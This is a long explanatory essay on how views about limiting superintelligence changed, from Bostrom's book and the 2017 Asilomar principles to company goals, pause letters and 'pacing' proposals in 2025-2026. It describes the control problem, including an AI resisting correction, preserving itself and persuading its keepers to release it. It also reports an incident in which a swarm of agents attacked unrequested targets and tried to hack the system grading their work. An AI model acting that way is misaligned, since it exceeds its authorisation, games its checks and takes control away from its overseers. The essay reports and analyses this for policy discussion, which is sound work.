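# How views on limiting superintelligence changed, from Asilomar 2017 to the 2025 race

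## Bostrom's 2014 book and the Asilomar principles of 2017

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Researchers have long argued about whether anyone can build it, but the debate over whether anyone should, and on what terms, changed a great deal in under a decade. In January 2017 leading AI researchers and company heads met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and agreed on a principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the common good. By 2025 several companies had named superintelligence as their goal, and a broad coalition was calling for a prohibition.

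The Asilomar principles' sentence on superintelligence almost exactly repeats one in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supplied much of the debate's vocabulary and an account of why competition between developers is dangerous, but he did not ask for a ban.

### The basic terms

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms "the best human brains" in nearly every area, and he counted social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community can do things no individual can, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it. The definition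 does not specify what the intellect runs on.

*Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's 2014 book, paraphrased the book's definition of superintelligence as intelligence that vastly exceeds human levels in virtually all areas. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) added that such a system could quickly bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances. Anyone drafting a law on superintelligence has to choose whether to compare it with people in general or with the best people in each field.

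Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard than superintelligence. It means AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work about as well as people can, or better. The route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one. Bostrom expected a self-improving system to design better hardware for itself and improve its own source code. He thought going from roughly human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

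In the book he expressed this as a ratio, with intelligence growing at a rate equal to the effort applied ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of further improvement ("recalcitrance"). Past a "crossover point" the system itself supplies most of the effort, and growth could become very fast. Brundage collected the views of doubters. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many skills with no single way to improve them all, so one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that funding a technology strongly drives its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suspected that complexity might block further progress in AI. The dispute matters for limits because if the final stretch to superintelligence takes days, any rules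 have to exist before it begins.

### The control problem and the race

The control problem is the problem of getting a system far more capable than its makers to do what they want. Bostrom derived it from two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful, including staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together, these claims imply that a powerful agent whose goal is slightly wrong will have reasons to resist correction. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, whom Brundage quotes, gave the example of an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy and entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Confining the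 machine may not help, since it might persuade its keepers to let it out.

Brundage judged that none of the book's better solutions was detailed enough to implement soon. Developers would need time, which a race would reduce.

Bostrom's race dynamic arises when several teams are close to building the first such AI and there is a very large prize for finishing first. Each team's performance depends on its capability, less a penalty for its safety precautions. A team that cuts its precautions gains on its rivals, they cut theirs in response, and every team ends up with less safety than it began with. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out the mathematics. Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first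 AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

As an illustration, take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included.

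- Both begin at full safety. One considers cutting its precautions by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so it expects to gain 0.01.
- The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. That costs 0.005, so the cut pays.
- The rival makes the same calculation. Both go on cutting until *s* = 0.5, where victory is worth half as much as before and a further cut would gain 0.005 and cost 0.005.

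The chance of disaster is now one half, and each team's expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither has gained an advantage over the other. If enmity is halved to *e* = 0.5, the first cut in safety would add 0.005 to a team's expected payoff and subtract 0.005, so neither team has a reason to move from full safety. In general, with *n* teams that don't know anyone's capabilities, safety settles at µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Five teams at full enmity (*e* = 1) would settle at 0.2.

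Mild rivalry is this harmless only while the teams don't know each other's capabilities or their own. If both teams can see both capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the chance of disaster at about 67% for the bitter pair and 42% for the milder one. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. The model therefore gives some support to trust-building and mergers, and rather less to the idea that openness about progress makes everyone safer.

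Grace's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 28* (2015), criticized the book's looser wording, which treats precautions purely as a disadvantage. If they were, nobody would take any, even without a race. Because winning is worth nothing if the world is ruined, she expected many versions of the race to produce less safety than people would want, but still some. Miles Brundage, in a comment printed alongside, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality. He argued that safety and capability might not trade off so neatly, because customers may reward careful firms, and AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be any good. Both objections weaken the model's numbers, but not the narrower point that a developer may take less care with a rival close behind than it would alone.

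### Why collaboration and not a ban

Bostrom's reasons for proposing something other than a ban on the contest are spread over several works, and the plainest is that he expected superintelligence to arrive anyway. In 2003 he wrote that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it sooner or later. This expectation rests on what he called the technological completion conjecture. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives it as the hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological effort does not cease. A lasting ban would try to stop one line of that effort, so the conjecture cannot by itself show that a ban would fail.

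Bostrom also saw reasons not to delay. A superintelligence might end disease and ageing, and protect humanity from other dangers such as weapons built with advanced nanotechnology. In 2003 he concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible". He is more guarded in the book, but according to *Superintelligence 27*, another instalment of the reading group, he still notes that concern for people now alive favours speed, because they may die before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom and colleagues kept "expeditious progress" on their list of aims, alongside AI safety.

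Bostrom still did not oppose slowing down. Under the book's principle of differential technological development, society should delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom and colleagues even contemplated strict suppression of dangerous knowledge if nothing milder would avert a catastrophe. In the book, he also counted slower progress among the expected benefits of collaboration between projects, along with more safety, more sharing of safety ideas, less damage from conflict and a fairer distribution of the gains. Collaboration was meant to achieve much of what a ban would, without giving up the benefits of superintelligence.

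Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early, while nobody knew who stood to gain most. But early on, hardly anyone took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate over it, so he suggested beginning with a statement of principle. His common good principle, on page 254, holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom and colleagues later explained why fairness supports this principle. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so she should also share the benefit. That would compensate her for the risk but give her no say in whether anyone takes it.

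Brundage called the principle worthy but doubted that it represented much progress, since people had long called for building values into technology. A participant in Grace's reading group said that everyone would favour the principle before anyone pulled ahead, but that whoever did would be unlikely to share.

### Asilomar, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, set out to find what the field could agree on. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first gathered reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles, which they revised heavily after surveying the attendees before the meeting. At Asilomar, small breakout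 groups reviewed the draft, added some principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

People still cite the result largely because of who attended. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook as speaking about human-level AI on the Saturday morning. That afternoon's session was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Bostrom gave a talk, and Elon Musk joined him and Hassabis on a panel about what would follow if the field succeeded. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, discussed the technical research agenda. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had blogged about the dangers of superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, sat on a panel about law. Ilya Sutskever,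 Shane Legg and Larry Page also attended, and an earlier workshop had debated whether recursive self-improvement would be fast, slow or impossible. Musk was also one of the sponsors. He had recently given $10 million for AI safety research, including $1.5 million for a centre that Bostrom led, so the book, the money and the meeting were connected.

### The five longer-term principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall under three headings, and the last, "Longer-term Issues", holds numbers 19 to 23.

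Principle 19, Capability Caution, states that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". It advises against planning as if superintelligence were impossible, but leaves open whether it is possible.

Principle 20, Importance, describes advanced AI as a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth" that deserves care and resources to match. The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training quoted this principle.

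Principle 21, Risks, calls for planning and mitigation efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", and singles out catastrophic and existential risks. Expected impact means probability multiplied by severity, so a small chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort. People disagreed about the probability, and the principle gives no estimate of it.

Principle 22, Recursive Self-Improvement, requires developers to apply "strict safety and control measures" to systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It is the most demanding of the five, but it still assumes that someone may build such systems.

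Principle 23, Common Good, is Bostrom's sentence with its clauses in a different order and one addition:

| | Bostrom, 2014 | Principle 23, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Superintelligence should be developed only" | "Superintelligence should only be developed" |
| Who benefits | "for the benefit of all of humanity" | "for the benefit of all humanity" |
| By what values | "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" | "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" |
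| Added at Asilomar | | "rather than one state or organization" |

The added words rule out a government or company building superintelligence for its own benefit, a danger Bostrom had described in 2003. They don't limit who may build it, so a single company could work in secret and still comply, provided it intended to benefit everyone.

Taken strictly, the word "only" in Principle 23 bans superintelligence unless it serves widely shared ideals and all of humanity. But the principles include no test for whether an ideal is widely shared and no capability threshold at which the strict measures of Principle 22 begin. They also name nobody to verify compliance and set no penalty for violations, so in practice each developer judges its own case. None of the 23 principles prohibits building superintelligence outright. Under Principle 5, competing teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting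 on safety standards", but the Future of Life Institute, in its own discussion of racing, accepted that companies cannot survive if they don't compete.

### What a 90% vote finds

Two signatories read Principle 19 in opposite ways. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that as a scientist he of course agreed with it, but that it bothered him. It seemed to him to imply an immediate danger of superhuman general intelligence, which distracted from likelier problems such as job losses or a terrorist using an AI system to commit murder. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, wanted to go further than the text. He argued that AI safety researchers should assume that AI will become maximally capable, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case, and that this assumption would do no harm if it turned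 out to be wrong. Principle 19 was compatible with both Weld's view that the subject was getting too much attention and Yampolskiy's view that it needed far more, because it doesn't address how much attention the subject deserves.

Because each principle needed the approval of at least 90% of participants, the process tended to select statements that few people objected to. The vote is good evidence that in 2017 people who built AI considered it respectable to talk about superintelligence and existential risk, and to hold that the benefits should go to everyone. This was worth establishing because only two years earlier newspapers had run pieces claiming to debunk such worries. But the vote is weak evidence of whether participants wanted anyone to build superintelligence, since Principle 23 could be supported both by someone who hoped to build it soon and by someone who thought the principle's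 conditions would never be met.

The 90% threshold also does not show that 90% of participants supported the whole list. A different tenth of them could have withheld support from each principle, so with 23 principles it is possible that nobody supported all of them. For the five longer-term principles alone, at least half the participants must have supported all five. Attendance therefore does not show how Altman, Amodei or anyone else voted on a given principle.

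The Asilomar principles gained support easily because they asked little of those who endorsed them. They have since collected 5,720 signatures, 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers. In 2018 the California legislature endorsed all 23 as guiding values for AI development and policy. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) records a Senate vote of 39 to 0. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the resolution historic but also states that the principles set no enforceable rules. Five years later the Assembly passed a nearly identical resolution by 74 to 0, but it failed after reaching a Senate committee, as CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) shows. The analysis prepared for its Assembly hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), lists no organisations as having registered support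 or opposition.

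## What AI companies said they were building, 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman, who sat on the 2017 Asilomar panel about law, published his views on superintelligence in 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not exist yet. He kept writing about the subject as head of OpenAI, so readers can compare what he said before and after he began running an AI company.

### Altman before OpenAI

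Altman (2015) wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but less likely to kill everyone. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic and, like Bostrom, thought the machine could wipe people out without malice, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands.

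The remedy came in a second post. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, called on all governments to regulate the technology, and thought the United States would need a new agency to do it. His main proposals were these:

- Governments would look for groups that were training such a system or already getting significant help from one. Companies could keep their methods secret but would periodically show regulators what their systems could do.
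- Past a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, submit code to outside review, and have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement.
- The first superhuman system would have to obey built-in rules. It could not harm humanity, it would detect rival systems but leave them alone, and otherwise it would have no effect on the world.
- Groups that complied would get plenty of funding, especially for safety research.

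Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules in, and he doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors. Still, requiring human approval of every round is more specific than Asilomar's Principle 22, which required only "strict" measures. He did not suggest that nobody should build superintelligence. He expected it eventually, probably decades later, and hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He also made little case for building it, since he did not consider a good outcome the default.

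Altman had no AI products to sell when he wrote the posts, so they are better evidence of belief than most later statements. They are not entirely disinterested, because by December he was helping to announce OpenAI, a lab that might have qualified for the funding he proposed. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario [Amodei]".

### OpenAI's terms in 2023

Half a year after the launch of ChatGPT, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever returned to regulation in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They now described superintelligence as something OpenAI was working towards, rather than a distant threat that somebody might create, and listed three things needed to get there safely.

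The first was coordination among the leading developers. Governments could merge many of the existing projects into one, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. OpenAI gave no figure for the limit.

The second was an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover any project above a set level of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could voluntarily adopt some of the rules it would be likely to set, and individual countries could then do the same. The third was the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI described as an open research question.

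Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would not need licences or audits. OpenAI placed existing systems below it, comparing their risks to those of other internet technologies. The proposal would therefore have placed heavy duties on OpenAI's future systems but hardly any on the products it was already selling.

OpenAI had two reasons for continuing to develop superintelligence. It expected the technology to make the world much better, with faster growth and help on problems people cannot solve alone. It also thought that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the benefits are so large, the cost of building falls every year and more groups keep joining in. Stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

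This second reason is hard to reconcile with the proposal, because an authority that could find every large project and enforce a yearly growth limit would already have many of the tools needed to stop growth entirely. OpenAI could answer that developers would cheat less under a limit that still let them advance, which is plausible. But that would make the objection to a halt more about incentives than surveillance, and the people who later drafted treaties had to deal with both.

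OpenAI's promise on safety research did not last long in its original form. Time reported in January 2025 that the company had disbanded its team for steering superintelligent systems after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### Superintelligence as a declared goal

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their launch statement, they said its only product would be a safe superintelligence. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, a limit that they alone would judge. They argued that having nothing else to sell would shield them from short-term commercial pressure.

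OpenAI had usually described its mission in terms of AGI. In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the company now knew how to build AGI and had started to aim beyond it, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". He argued that superintelligent tools could speed up science far beyond what people manage alone, and so increase abundance. In 2015 he had wanted developers past a checkpoint to work on isolated computers, but he now thought the best way to make a system safe was to release it gradually, giving society time to adapt and OpenAI a chance to learn from experience.

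Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, opened with the claim that "the takeoff has started". Altman wrote that researchers were using AI to do AI research faster, and that progress would obviously change if they could fit a decade's work into a year. He conceded that this was different from a system rewriting its own code with no human involved, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He had once wanted humans to approve each step of this process, but now he wrote about it mostly as good news.

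Altman proposed that developers first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. This is close to the Asilomar common good principle, with wide access as the way to honour it. Neither 2025 post mentions human extinction or an international inspectorate. Altman now described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025), he wrote that the company was almost certain to build superintelligence within another decade.

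Meta changed course more abruptly. In a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, which Fortune obtained and printed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he was putting all of Meta's large-model work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way". Most of the memo is about people he had hired, and it contains nothing about safety.

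A month later, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter signed "Mark", promised everyone a superintelligence of their own. It contrasted this with unnamed rivals who wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". Zuckerberg acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as open source, but he did not call for an outside body to check this. He justified continuing to build superintelligence on grounds of personal freedom, and he expected the rest of the decade to decide whether AI would empower people or replace them.

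In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team and a goal he called "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* he rejected the idea of a race to AGI and described systems that would serve people, stay within set limits and mostly tackle particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. His tone had changed since the start of the year, when Time quoted him calling categorical declarations about AGI on current hardware ungrounded and "over the top". Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had also changed, and a new agreement announced on 28 October allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own.

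At least one large Chinese company used the same language. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was artificial superintelligence able to improve itself and surpass people. He linked this goal to a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure. Alibaba rents out computing power, so the speech was also a sales pitch. Wu's wording did not represent the whole Chinese industry, since DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up that drew the most attention that year, described its goal as AGI.

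### One word for several machines

These companies were not all describing the same thing.

| Source | What "superintelligence" meant |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" |
| Altman, January 2025 | Tools that speed up discovery and innovation well beyond unaided human ability |
| Meta, July 2025 | An assistant that knows its user deeply, shares their view through smart glasses and helps with their goals |
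| Alibaba, September 2025 | A system that improves itself and surpasses people |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Very capable systems, often for a single field, kept within limits |

A rule against AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains would cover what Wu described, but it might well miss a medical system that outperforms every doctor and does nothing else. It is harder to tell whether the rule would cover Meta's plans, because Zuckerberg's letter began with AI systems that had started improving themselves and then discussed glasses and being a better friend. Fortune, describing his memo, explained superintelligence as AI that goes beyond human level "at most cognitive tasks", a much weaker standard than Bostrom's. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, noted that the term had no agreed formal definition.

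In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Because the order applied the term to AI in general, anyone counting mentions of superintelligence by companies or officials after that date will have to check what the speaker meant.

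The spending is easier to compare than the definitions. Fortune put Meta's planned spending for 2025 at $64 billion to $72 billion, compared with $28 billion of capital spending in 2023. Meta also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in a deal that brought in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the new labs, and it tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence. Goldman reported that OpenAI and its partners intended to put $500 billion into data centres. Spending on this scale shows that the companies were serious about building much more powerful AI, but not that anyone expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since the same data centres would also serve ordinary chatbots and, in Meta's case, advertising. Meta had another motive for a grand announcement, because its latest models had disappointed and it was losing researchers to competitors.

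### The turn to pacing in 2026

During 2026 some of the same leaders began asking for AI to slow down. In January Amodei, now head of Anthropic, warned in an essay quoted on Lockwood's website that AI might be one or two years from building its successor autonomously. By September he thought the process had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

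Amodei was also concerned about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, to check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

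Amodei ranked several possible agreements for that last step by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. It also resembles the yearly growth limit that OpenAI suggested in 2023.

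Within days, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman accepted that the shift would have drawbacks but thought they were justified to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*).

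The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

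Amodei went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators a place inside the company. The law would also cap the speed of recursive self-improvement, so that it never ran its full course, and pace frontier development in general. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new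 model to improve later ones.

None of this amounts to support for a prohibition. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Pacing lets developers keep building more capable systems, but they take longer over each one and outsiders check the work, whereas a prohibition bars everyone from building the system, either permanently or until stated conditions are met.

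Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's proposal to stop developers from training or releasing models past set levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". For a developer who could not make those improvements, this would work as a ban. Amodei rejects a general halt, but Anthropic's own delay is technically a small pause, which the company imposed on one training run.

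### Belief and interest

Critics quickly pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, stood to gain from the slowdown he proposed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of making a case for ending open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company gives up much less if it can make its competitors slow down too than if it slows down alone.

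Amodei is unusually open about how public safety commitments also help Anthropic hire and put pressure on its rivals. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. These benefits could explain Anthropic's public stand on safety even if it were insincere, though they don't show that it is.

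Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. Anthropic's six-week delay and its commitment of 100 staff are real sacrifices, and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". He announced it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following a record sale that raised $81 billion, so the announcement could neither have helped sell those shares nor deterred their buyers. OpenAI had slowed development of its Astra model in August over cybersecurity concerns, before Amodei's first essay, and ABC News reported that it was holding off on its own share sale that year while it continued its safety efforts. Musk's three-word statement required no sacrifice, and Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

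Altman's reasons are harder to determine, because his view of the danger seems to have changed less than his view of the remedy. In January 2025, in an interview that Time quotes, he said he could believe the risks were real and still think the only way to address them was "to ship product and learn". Ten years earlier he had proposed regulators and checkpoints. He may have learned from releasing ChatGPT that gradual deployment works, but OpenAI needed to ship products regardless, because it was losing billions of dollars a year and did not expect a profit until 2029. His writings and interviews don't show whether he came to this view before or after OpenAI needed the revenue.

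Financial as well as scientific considerations could affect whether OpenAI described its goal as "AGI" or "superintelligence." Time reported that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI, which their agreement reportedly defined as a system able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, then $100 billion. OpenAI's board would make the final decision on whether it had achieved AGI.

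Altman's belief that someone was very likely to build superhuman machine intelligence eventually does seem older than the incentives, since he held it in 2015, when he had no AI company to defend. OpenAI's claim in 2023 that stopping would be risky and difficult rests on much the same expectation, and so does Amodei's warning in 2026 that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The companies have also used this expectation to justify every decision to continue. Only Amodei attached a condition, writing that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop".

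## Open letters and polls, 2023 to 2026

Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic lost faith in its ability to build AI safely, which leaves that judgement to Anthropic. Campaigners had wanted to take that judgement away from the companies since 2023. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI lab for a temporary halt. In May, company heads signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

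| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is to stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Not applicable | No fixed period |
| Who must act | AI labs, or governments if the labs refuse | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
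| What ends the halt | The period runs out, with shared safety protocols in place | Not applicable | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Reason given | A race to build systems that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control | Risk of extinction | Companies' stated goal of building superintelligence, and dangers from lost livelihoods to extinction |

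### The six-month pause

The pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. The signatories cited Asilomar's Principle 20, which calls for planning advanced AI with commensurate care, and complained that "this level of planning and management is not happening". OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might have to limit the growth of compute. "That point is now," the signatories wrote. They called for a public and verifiable pause covering all the key developers, and a government moratorium if the developers did not quickly agree to pause. Other AI research could continue. The letter's main text does not use the word "superintelligence".

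Six months seems too short for the work the signatories wanted done. Labs and independent experts were to write safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", while policymakers set up new regulators, liability rules and an auditing system. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the organisers conceded that this would take longer than six months and hoped the pause would build political will for it. Nobody knew how to meet the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard, so a developer who took it literally could not have resumed on schedule. The letter therefore came close to setting a condition for ending the pause, even though it asked for a short one.

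Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). His criticism was fair, since "more powerful than GPT-4" does not specify how to measure power. The institute replied that total training computation is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

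Other critics feared that foreign rivals would catch up. The institute answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system they may be unable to control. The first point applies only to a short pause, and the institute had just accepted that the real work would take longer.

Some people thought the letter fed the hype about AI. The institute replied that it knew of no natural barrier to AGI, and that existing systems were dangerous enough already. In 2022, for instance, researchers had shown that a model meant for finding drugs could design new biochemical weapons. Others thought the letter distracted from present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The institute said that it worked on those too and that nobody had to choose which to address.

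The pause letter leaked before its planned release, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never signed. The institute tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top. It also said that, apart from a few experts it had consulted, the signatories had no part in writing the letter, and that not all of them agreed with every word. A signature on the letter is reasonable evidence that someone wanted AI development to slow down, but weaker evidence that they wanted the specific pause it proposed.

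No such pause followed. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that governments took more interest in regulating AI, but the companies kept accelerating and spent enormous sums on infrastructure. The institute believed that the labs wanted a pause but felt unable to take one while competitors kept going. At the time, it had little evidence for this beyond the labs' public comments about risk.

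### A sentence that company heads could sign

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It held that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority", on a level with dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

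Company heads could sign because the sentence required nothing of them, whereas a pause on systems beyond GPT-4 would have interrupted their main business. The sentence has no capability threshold, deadline or regulator, and a "global priority" is as much a task for governments as for developers. The company heads also didn't have to change their minds in public. Altman had been giving the same warning since 2015, and OpenAI had proposed its international inspectorate that same month.

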